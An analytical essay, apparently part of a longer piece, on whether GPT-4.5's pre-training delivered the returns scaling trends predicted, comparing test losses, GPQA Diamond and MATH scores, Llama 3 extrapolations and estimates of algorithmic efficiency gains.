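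A developer can also lower its loss on code by training on more code, without making the model better at anything else. Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this objection to OpenAI's figures. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his conclusions changed little whichever set he used, which weakens the objection. But his models date from January 2025 to July 2026, so he can't tell from them whether OpenAI put more code into GPT-4.5's training text than into GPT-4's.

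### The reports about Orion

OpenAI called the model Orion before its release. Transformer recounts that headlines in autumn 2024 declared that scaling was dead and that AI companies were reportedly no longer gaining enough from more pre-training compute. According to other reports, OpenAI had stopped and restarted the training run. When Kantrowitz asked Chen about this, Chen did not deny it but said that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4 and its reasoning models.

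Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a newsletter article from late 2024, argued that OpenAI would already have been selling Orion if it were dramatically better than existing models. The company had just begun selling a $200-a-month subscription for the best version of o1, its first reasoning model, so it evidently believed that some customers would pay a lot for a strong model. The lack of a release was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Orion's training run had probably ended only in September, and a new model still needs post-training and safety testing. OpenAI released Orion less than three months after the subscription went on sale, starting with the $200 subscribers.

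The most direct report, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025), came out on release day. It cites two former employees who said that OpenAI had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, but that the model never showed the across-the-board jump in ability that the name required. By this account, OpenAI chose the name GPT-4.5 because the results were modest, whereas in Chen's account the name followed from the forecast.

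The former employees' account is hard to reconcile with the amount of compute. By OpenAI's convention, GPT-5 needed about 100 times GPT-4's compute, and Tootoonchian said the team was aiming for ten. Some staff may have expected better algorithms and data to provide the other factor of ten in effective compute. Or people outside the pre-training team may have assumed that the next big model would be GPT-5. Kahn does not say what jobs his sources had held. Altman and his colleagues, however, described their original goal after they knew the result and had named the model.

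Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. This is an outsider's belief about what OpenAI thought, so it is weaker evidence than Kahn's interviews. Publicly, Altman warned on release day that the model "won't crush benchmarks", as Kahn reports, but in April he and his colleagues said that people had liked it much more than they expected.

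### The losses that OpenAI published in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of the test loss, so "log-perplexity" is the loss itself. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.48, as if the model were choosing among about two and a half equally likely tokens each time.

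According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the figures cover 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other losses come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply, which also gives scores on AECI, an index of overall capability. The middle column restates each loss as a probability.

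| Model | Test loss on OpenAI's code | Probability of the correct token | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

GPT-4.5's loss was 3.7% lower than GPT-4's and 3.1% lower than GPT-4o's, so the choice of baseline makes little difference on this measure. For a tenfold increase in training compute, the published formulas predict reductions in loss from 1.5% to 10.9%, a range too wide to show whether 3.7% was on trend.

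OpenAI's earlier models provide a better basis for a prediction. Loss fell by 8.1% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If GPT-4 used ten times GPT-3.5's compute, as the naming convention implies, a power law with no floor predicts another 8.1% fall for the next tenfold increase, which would have given GPT-4.5 a loss of 0.836. A floor makes the predicted fall smaller, but the floor can't be higher than about 0.76, the loss a later OpenAI model reached. With a floor of 0.76, the predicted loss is 0.858. GPT-4.5's actual loss was 0.876, so it achieved only 46% to 65% of the predicted fall.

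This result depends heavily on GPT-3.5's training compute, which is unpublished. If GPT-3.5 used no more compute than GPT-3, then GPT-4 used about 67 times as much as GPT-3.5. Each tenfold increase then accounts for a smaller part of the 8.1%, and the same two curves predict 0.869 and 0.879 for GPT-4.5, with the actual figure between them. So the published losses fit Chen's claim if the increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was much larger than tenfold, but count against it if the increase was only tenfold.

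OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens are 3% longer on average, each carries about 3% more information and the loss per token rises by about 3%, nearly as much as the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. In that case GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by more than the table shows. The same post says that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small, and that Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. The post expresses doubt about Ord's concern but does not rule it out.

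OpenAI plotted its models' losses against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures but wanted the same chart with training compute on the x-axis, which is needed to test a scaling law. Outsiders now know GPT-4.5's loss fairly precisely, but they still don't know its training compute or what loss OpenAI had predicted.

The later models on the chart are evidence against reading GPT-4.5 as a sign that pre-training had stopped working. Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation group METR, find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI would match GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 in under three months. Without compute figures, outsiders can't tell how much of this improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

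### How the loss could be on target and the model still disappoint

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI and used roughly 12 times the training compute, on the middle estimates. o1, which OpenAI released before GPT-4.5, scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with the same loss. OpenAI got that gain from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and the training rewards its successes. When the company began planning GPT-4.5 in about 2023, pre-training was the main way to make a better model. By the time it finished GPT-4.5, it also had reinforcement learning, which improved scores more.

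On this index, Anthropic gained as many points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet as OpenAI did from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, even though the Claude models' loss barely changed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 scored higher than 3.6 Sonnet, the model in You's complaint, though it could still have been worse at coding. It scored lower than 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the same week.

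People inside OpenAI could therefore have been disappointed even if the loss had matched the forecast very closely. They had reason to compare the model with o1 and Claude, and a loss forecast doesn't predict how it would compare with either. This is compatible with Ord's view that returns fell even if loss stayed on trend.

The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, because the other models did. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI could use the new model's knowledge to build better reasoning models, and the speakers in April also said that better pre-training helps a model generalise. But OpenAI's next models did not have GPT-4.5's low loss. Don't Worry About the Vase reads the chart as showing that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 and that the next big improvements in pre-training began with GPT-5.3. OpenAI seems to have decided that GPT-4.5's lower loss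 did not justify the cost of running such a large model.

### The dispute over loss as a yardstick

Pachocki published the figures to argue that AI companies should adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with a broader call for companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

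The case for using loss is that it has kept falling as models have become more capable, while many benchmarks have become too easy to be useful. Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. But he identified the first threshold only after a model had crossed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. GPT-4.5's developers could likewise forecast the model's loss, but not how much users would benefit from it.

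Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, and shares Anthropic's own loss curve. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. So a loss of 0.876 on OpenAI's code can't show whether GPT-4.5 was a better base model than any Claude.

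Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Pachocki concedes part of this, saying that a chain of thought does not reduce perplexity. The clearest example is o3, which scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o even though its loss was only 0.002 lower. Lorica (2026) compares the same two models in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

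Kaplan also objects, in oaoage's summary, that developers can change the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives some of the real tokens zero probability, yet it could be as capable as any other. Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. This objection applies to Pachocki's policy but not to GPT-4.5, because OpenAI faced no such cap in 2025.

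Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve in ways that aren't reflected in their loss. He fitted his 19 models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) therefore came without any improvement in loss. He warns that this may not hold for closed models such as OpenAI's.

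If it does carry over even roughly, loss is a fair way to judge whether OpenAI's pre-training run worked, as long as GPT-4.5 is compared with OpenAI's other base models and the comparison allows for the change of tokenizer. Loss is a poor way to judge the finished product or to compare GPT-4.5 with o1 or Claude. Chen's claim of the "same returns" could hold for loss but not for benchmark scores. Those scores are public, and Epoch AI has drawn trend lines through many of them.

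## Graduate-level science questions: GPQA Diamond against Epoch AI's trend line

GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is one of the better public tests of Chen's claim, because Epoch AI has fitted a trend between training compute and scores on it and has also tested GPT-4.5. The trend implies a score of about 61% for a model with GPT-4.5's training compute. GPT-4.5 scored 69%, so it shows no shortfall on this test. It is much less clear whether GPT-4.5 improved more than its compute would predict, because models typically score about 7 percentage points above or below the trend line, and some newer models beat it by more than GPT-4.5 did.

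### The questions

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions and tried to make them impossible to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the human scores. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending over half an hour on average with full access to the web. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions the experts later judged flawed.

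The Diamond set consists of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Guessing yields 25%, and each question is worth about half a percentage point. The checkers' scores can't serve as a human baseline because the set includes only questions they got right. OpenAI therefore recruited other experts with PhDs, who scored just under 70%, according to press coverage quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

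The three subjects vary in difficulty for models. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o scored about 62% in biology and 60% in physics but only 40% in chemistry.

### Epoch AI's trend line

Epoch AI (2024) opened a public collection of test results in November 2024, starting with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems. It runs both tests itself, using the post-trained chat version of each model with the developer's default settings. The prompt contains no worked examples but includes instructions to think step by step and finish with a line giving the letter of the answer. Epoch AI runs most models through the whole set of questions 16 times and averages the results.

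Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared these scores with estimates of training compute. Below 1e24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the original GPT-4's compute, most models did little better than guessing. Some did worse, because an answer in the wrong format gets no credit. Above 1e24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

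The analysis could include only models with a compute estimate, which excluded o1 and many other top scorers. Epoch AI's accompanying table lists 48 models, the newest from October 2024, but only 20 have a compute figure, and 14 of those are at or above 1e24 FLOP. The highest figure is 3.8e25 FLOP, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4.5 probably used about seven times as much compute, so applying the trend to it means extending the line well past its last point.

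The slope is also less certain than "12 points" suggests. An ordinary least-squares line through those 14 models rises by only about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 3. Most of the gap between 4 and 12 comes from two models by the Chinese company DeepSeek that scored 42% and 43% with very little compute. Without them the slope is 9. Denain discusses newer models that are not in the table, so the 12 probably comes from a larger set. A slope of 12 predicts a larger improvement for GPT-4.5 than 4 or 9 would, so it is a sensible choice for testing whether the model fell short.

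### What the line predicts for GPT-4.5

Llama 3.1 405B is the natural starting point, because it is the closest of the 14 to GPT-4.5 in compute and Meta disclosed the figure. It scored 51%. For a model with training compute C, the prediction is:

score = 51 + 12 × log₁₀(C / 3.8e25)

At 2e26 FLOP this gives 60%, and at 3e26 it gives 62%. The middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.6e26 FLOP, gives 61%.

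Uncertainty about the training compute has little effect on the prediction, since doubling the compute adds only 3.6 points. The 80% range of 1.4e26 to 4.7e26 FLOP corresponds to predicted scores of 58% to 64%. If OpenAI trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, the middle estimate doubles and the prediction becomes 65%. Only the highest estimate, 1.1e27 FLOP, raises the prediction to 69%.

### What GPT-4.5 scored

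OpenAI published two scores for GPT-4.5: 71.4% in its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), and 69.5% in a table in *simple-evals*, its public library of test code. Epoch AI got 69% in its own tests. Epoch AI's score is the best one to compare with the trend because it tested GPT-4.5 and the models on the line in nearly the same way.

The choice makes little difference because all three scores are above the prediction. Epoch AI also compared eight developers' claimed scores with its own and found no significant differences; the largest gap was 2.8 points. The only OpenAI model in that comparison was GPT-5.

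The scores below are percentages. Epoch AI overhauled its testing software in February 2025, so older models have two results.

| Model | Epoch AI, 2024 table | Epoch AI, later table | OpenAI's *simple-evals* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 30 | 27 | – |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 33 | 31 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 43 | 42 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | – | 47 | 49.3 |
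| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 49 | 49 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 49 | 49 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | – | 48 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 51 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 69 | 69.5 |
| o1 | – | 76 and 77 | 75.7 |
| o3-mini | – | 74 and 77 | 67.6 to 77.2 |

GPT-4.5 beat the prediction by 8 points, or about 16 of the 198 questions. The next table compares its gain over each earlier model with the gain expected from compute alone. A tenfold increase in compute should add 12 points. By the middle estimates, GPT-4.5 used slightly more than ten times the compute of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the expected gain is 13 points.

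| Earlier model and source of scores | Earlier score | Gain to GPT-4.5 | Gain expected from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4, Epoch AI | 31% | 38 points | 13 points |
| GPT-4o, Epoch AI | 49% | 20 points | 13 points |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's launch post | 53.6% | 17.8 points | 13 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI | 51% | 18 points | 10 points |

### Why the gain over the original GPT-4 is so large

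A gain of 38 points is almost three times what the trend predicts (with the older GPT-4 score of 33%, the gain is 36 points). Much of it reflects how badly the original GPT-4 did, so on its own it overstates the success of scaling. A line through the average of the 14 models, with a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, passes 45% at GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 scored 33% in the same table, 12 points lower, which is about as well as a typical model with a tenth of its compute.

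OpenAI closed that gap before it released GPT-4.5. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42% in November 2023 and 47% the following April, and GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024. If GPT-4o used about as much training compute as GPT-4, as the middle estimates suggest, OpenAI gained 18 points with almost no extra compute. GPT-4.5 inherited at least some of those improvements, so the tenfold increase in compute can't account for the full 38-point gain.

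The GPT-4 baseline is a little uncertain. Epoch AI could not obtain results for the version OpenAI released in March 2023, so it used the June update. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, which would cut the gain to 30 points, still more than twice the expected 13.

GPT-4o is a better baseline for isolating the effect of compute, because it is closer to GPT-4.5 in date and methods. GPT-4.5's gain of 18 to 20 points over GPT-4o still exceeds the expected 13. The expected gain may be only 5 to 10 points if GPT-4o's training compute was about 4e25 to 1e26 FLOP, the range of the higher estimates in the forum thread *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5*.

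OpenAI's own scores for GPT-4o range from 46.0% for the November 2024 version to 53.6% in the launch post. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised one version's score from 50.6% to 56.1%. The size of GPT-4.5's gain therefore depends on which GPT-4o score it is measured against. In *simple-evals* alone, the gain ranges from 16 to 24 points, but all of these figures are above 13.

### Sampling error, prompts and scatter

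With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the errors for GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B were independent, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 4 points. Both models answered the same questions, so some of the error probably cancels. An excess of 8 points is therefore unlikely, though not impossible, to result only from luck in the choice of questions.

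Changes to how the test is run can affect scores more than sampling does. Anthropic claimed 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% and attributed the gap to differences in settings. Epoch AI also changed its software between the two sets of results, as described in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025). Most scores moved by a few points, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, fell from 70% to 50%, and Yi-1.5-34B, a Chinese model, rose from 6% to 32%. Swings that big must come from something like answer formats or cut-off replies rather than scientific knowledge. This problem doesn't seem to affect the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 51% both times.

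The bigger difficulty is that models with the same compute get very different scores. The 14 models miss a line with a slope of 12 by a root-mean-square average of about 7 points, and three of them miss it by 12 or more. GPT-4.5 is 8 points above the line if it starts from Llama 3.1 405B, and 11 points above if it passes through the average of the 14. Neither gap would be unusual among the 14 models. A score of 45% would have been strong evidence that GPT-4.5 was below trend, and its actual score of 69% rules that out. But a gap this size above the line could easily come from OpenAI's data and methods being somewhat better than the average developer's.

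### Old and new models on one line

The scores scatter around the line partly because it mixes models of different ages. Denain notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperform older ones with equal compute. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B, released in February 2024, scored 29% with 1.3e24 FLOP. Three months later, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with 1.0e24 FLOP. On Epoch AI's line, a tenfold increase in compute adds less than that 13-point difference. Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B came out three months apart with the same compute estimate, and Llama 3.1 scored 7 points higher in the 2024 table and 3 points higher in the later table.

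GPT-4.5 came out seven months after Llama 3.1 405B, so it should have had some of this advantage. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as tmychow assumes, it rises by a factor of 2.2 in seven months. That raises the predicted score by about 4 points, from 61% to 65%, and reduces the amount by which GPT-4.5 beat the prediction to 4 points. For the two years between the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the same adjustment adds 14 points to the expected gain, bringing it to about 28 points, which is still less than the actual gain of 38.

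GPT-4.5 compares less well with the newest models. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.3e24 FLOP. The line from Llama 3.1 405B predicts a score of 38% for that much compute, but the December 2024 version scored 57%, beating the line by 19 points, more than twice GPT-4.5's margin. GPT-4.5 used about 80 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored 12 points higher, a gain of about 6 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is half of Epoch AI's slope. An updated DeepSeek-V3 scored 68% in March 2025, one point below GPT-4.5.

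Two models from different companies can't establish a slope, and DeepSeek-V3 was unusually efficient. The other very large model of the period, xAI's Grok 3, supports the opposite conclusion. It scored 76%, 12 points above the 64% that the line gives for its estimated 4.6e26 FLOP. Whether GPT-4.5 was on trend for early 2025 therefore depends heavily on which contemporary models it is compared with. Its 69% is a low score for so much compute if DeepSeek's efficiency was available to OpenAI, but a good one compared with Llama 3.1 405B.

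Either way, a score in the high 60s soon stopped indicating a very large training run. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that scored 66% in Epoch AI's testing. Better post-training may also explain some of GPT-4.5's excess, but the GPQA scores alone can't separate the effects of post-training and pre-training.

### Contamination

GPT-4.5 may also have seen some of the questions during training. GPQA became public in November 2023, too late for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to have trained on it, but Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.5 came out later and could have. Epoch AI warns of this risk and puts its own test records behind a check that blocks bots.

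A little leakage would be enough to produce the result. At the predicted 61%, GPT-4.5 would have got about 77 questions wrong. Memorising the answers to 16 of those, about one in five, would raise its score to 69%. Larger models also memorise more of their training text, so leakage could make scaling look more useful than it is. This would weaken the comparison with the original GPT-4 most. It matters less for the comparison with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B, whose training text could also have included the questions. There is no direct evidence of leakage into GPT-4.5's training text, but outsiders cannot search that text to check.

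### A straight line through an S-shaped curve

GPQA Diamond scores may follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. Such a curve is steepest at about 62%, halfway between the score expected from guessing and a perfect score. The 14 models averaged 38%, where the curve is still fairly flat. GPT-4.5 was entering the steep part, so a slope measured on weaker models should underestimate its score.

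The size of this effect depends on which scores the 12-point slope best describes. If the slope applies at a score of 38%, a curve through Llama 3.1 405B's result reaches 68% at GPT-4.5's compute, almost exactly what Epoch AI measured. If it applies at 43%, the curve reaches 64%. The shape of the curve could therefore account for 3 to 7 of the 8 extra points. Also allowing for better methods would push the steeper curve's prediction above 69%. "On trend" therefore describes GPT-4.5's GPQA result better than "above trend".

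The benchmark's ceiling was too far above GPT-4.5's score to have limited the model much. By 2026, the best models were answering nearly every question correctly. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, so at most a handful of the questions can have wrong answers in the key. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* benchmark because the leading models all score about 95%, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the test clearly saturated. The 12-point slope could not have continued for long near those scores, but there was still room for it at 69%.

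### Why a good score still disappointed people

OpenAI's launch post reported scores of 71.4% for GPT-4.5 and 79.7% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Denain's trend line excludes such models, so GPT-4.5 could be on the line and still score lower than a model that cost far less to run.

OpenAI had already achieved a bigger gain with reasoning training. Its o1 model scored about 77% in Epoch AI's tests, 28 points more than GPT-4o. At 12 points per tenfold increase in pre-training compute, OpenAI would have needed more than 200 times the compute to match that gain. Even on a steeper curve, it would have needed far more than the tenfold increase that produced GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's general estimate is more cautious. It estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, and notes that the reduction varies with the benchmark.

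### MATH Level 5

Denain found a steeper trend on MATH Level 5, about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* describes the test as the 1,324 hardest problems in the test portion of MATH, a large collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. Models have to produce the answer themselves, so guessing rarely works.

Llama 3.1 405B scored 45%, which gives a prediction of 59% for GPT-4.5. The original GPT-4 scored 21% and GPT-4o 47% to 48%, but Epoch AI's published table has no score for GPT-4.5. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's figure of 87.1% on problems of all difficulty levels, against 76.6% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. That 10.5-point gain isn't comparable to the expected 17 to 18 points, because the easier problems leave less room to improve and OpenAI tested its newer models on a 500-question version of MATH.

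A Level 5 score would be weak evidence anyway, because the trend is far noisier than the one for GPQA Diamond. Qwen2.5-72B used little more than a third of the original GPT-4's compute but scored 58%, almost three times as high. GPT-4o mini matched the full GPT-4o at 48%. Epoch AI also warns that many developers have fine-tuned their models on mathematical material that may overlap with the test, so a high score can reflect practice on similar problems as much as training compute.

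## Predictions from the Llama 3 models and from a combined capability index

Epoch AI's GPQA trend line mixes models from many companies, which is one reason they scatter widely around it. Two other analyses reduce the noise, one by fitting the trend to a single family of models and the other by combining scores from dozens of benchmarks. In both, GPT-4.5 performs about as well as expected for its raw training compute. It is less clear whether it also gained everything that two years of better methods should have added since the original GPT-4.

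### Eight models from one company

In April 2025, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to predict how well GPT-4.5 should do. The *'GPT-4.5' directory*, a list of links kept by the writer Gwern, credits the analysis to Chow and Gross-Whitaker. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models between April and December 2024: two with 8 billion parameters, three with 70 billion, and one each with 1 billion, 3 billion and 405 billion.

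The Llama 3 family comes close to an experiment in which only training compute changes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that share a standard architecture and were trained in much the same way. Meta trained them on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, and the rest code and text in other languages. Better data could explain why a Chinese model beats a Llama model of equal compute, but it is much less likely to explain why one Llama model beats another. Chow and Gross-Whitaker also assumed that Meta's methods barely improved over the eight months.

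They fitted benchmark scores against training compute and extended the fit to 2.5e26 FLOP, ten times their estimate of 2.5e25 FLOP for GPT-4. They concluded that GPT-4.5 was "on track with, if not beating" the trend. Whitaker was slightly more reserved in an interview that month. According to TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), he said the model did a little better than predicted in some areas and a little worse in others.

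The post shows its results in charts, and its text gives no slopes or margins of error, but Meta's published scores allow a rough version of the same calculation. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters scored 51.9%, 68.0% and 73.8%, with training compute of about 7.2e23, 6.3e24 and 3.8e25 FLOP. A straight line through these scores rises 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute and reaches 86% at 2.5e26 FLOP. An S-shaped curve reaches 83%. OpenAI reported 87.1% for GPT-4.5, though on a slightly different selection of problems. On GPQA, a straight line through the same three models' scores predicts 61%, which matches Epoch AI's trend, and an S-shaped curve predicts 67%. OpenAI reported 71.4% at launch.

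In this reconstruction, GPT-4.5 scores 1 to 4 points above the Llama trend on MATH and 4 to 10 points above it on GPQA, which supports the post's conclusion. But the reconstruction uses only three models and two benchmarks, and the Llama family is a less controlled experiment than it appears.

### Problems with the Llama line

The prediction for GPT-4.5 extrapolates to 6.6 times the compute of the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters, and depends heavily on that model's score. In a straight-line fit to all eight models, an error of 5 points in that score would move the prediction by 3 points. The curve may also have been flattening. MATH scores rose by 17 points per tenfold increase in compute between the 8-billion and 70-billion models, but by only 7 points between the 70-billion and 405-billion models. If that slower pace had continued, the predicted score for GPT-4.5 would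 be only 80%.

According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the two smallest models by pruning the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, or removing parts of the network, rather than training them from scratch. It then used distillation to recover the lost performance, training the small models to match the probabilities that the 8-billion and 70-billion models gave to each possible next token. These probabilities teach a small model more than the correct token alone.

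This makes the smallest models better than their own training compute would suggest, which raises the low end of the trend line, flattens its slope and lowers the prediction for GPT-4.5. If distillation added 5 points to each of the two models' scores, it would lower the prediction from a straight line through all eight models by about 3 points. That could account for a small lead over the trend, though my rough MATH and GPQA fits leave these two models out.

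Meta also trained the small models on far more text than was compute-efficient for their size. It trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 39 tokens per parameter, which it considered close to the best use of its compute. It used about 210 for the 70-billion model and about 1,900 for the 8-billion model. For the smallest model, Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* (2024) gives 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens, or about 7,300 per parameter. Companies do this because small models are cheap to run, but it wastes training compute.

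This bias lowers the bottom of the line, the opposite of distillation's effect, and so makes the test harder for GPT-4.5. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model that divided its compute well between parameters and training data could have matched the 8-billion-parameter model's loss with half the compute, or with less than a fifth using the corrected constants. If scores follow loss, the line from the 8-billion to the 405-billion model overstates the return on well-divided compute by roughly 15% to 40%.

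Post-training is harder to correct for. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a fairly simple procedure in which Meta trained on example answers, kept the best of several attempts, and then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Meta also used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones at this stage, which again flattens the line. OpenAI had its own methods and data, so some of GPT-4.5's lead over the Llama trend may come from post-training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent only about $2 million on post-training GPT-4.5, a hundredth of the pre-training cost, but that could still have affected its scores. A reader commenting on Chow and Gross-Whitaker's post pointed out that nobody can separate the two effects without access to the base models.

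The same training step can affect Llama 3 models of different sizes differently. In one experiment, Meta finished pre-training on practice problems from GSM8K and MATH. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on the two benchmarks by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively, but barely changed the 405-billion-parameter model's. Meta says it left such practice sets out of the final models' training.

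Finally, the assumption that Meta's methods stayed nearly fixed during those eight months looks doubtful. Its three 70-billion-parameter models used about the same pre-training compute, but their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, explained below, rose from 122.6 in April to 125.5 in July and 127.4 in December. At the rate scores rose with compute among the Llama 3.1 models, that gain of about 5 points would require four times the compute. However, each score is uncertain by several points, and the two 8-billion-parameter models show no such improvement.

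### Why ten times the compute can become 160 times

Chow and Gross-Whitaker describe a second method in a footnote. It starts from the original GPT-4's score and adds the improvement expected from the increase in effective compute. They assume that efficiency improves fourfold each year. Over the two years between the models:

effective compute = 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 times GPT-4's

A hundredfold increase is one generation, so a 160-fold increase is about 1.1 generations. By this method, GPT-4.5 should have improved on the original GPT-4 by a full generation, even though its raw compute rose by only half a generation.

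The first method doesn't need this adjustment because it predicts GPT-4.5's score without using GPT-4's. It uses a line through models that Meta released in 2024, which already include most of the improvements made since GPT-4. The second method starts from a model built with 2023 techniques, so it has to add those improvements separately.

According to the post, the two methods give very similar results. For that to happen, the original GPT-4 must have scored about as well as a Llama model with about 17 billion parameters, trained with one-sixteenth of GPT-4's compute (1.6e24 FLOP). The agreement is therefore only partly a second test of GPT-4.5, because it also checks the fourfold assumption.

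Fourfold a year is a reasonable figure, but estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and another estimate of about threefold. Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a median of sixteenfold and a weighted estimate of sixtyfold. GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4, so any error in the yearly figure is squared.

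| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over two years | Effective compute, with 10 times the raw compute | Generation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 40 times | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 9 times | 90 times | 1.0 |
| 4 times | 16 times | 160 times | 1.1 |
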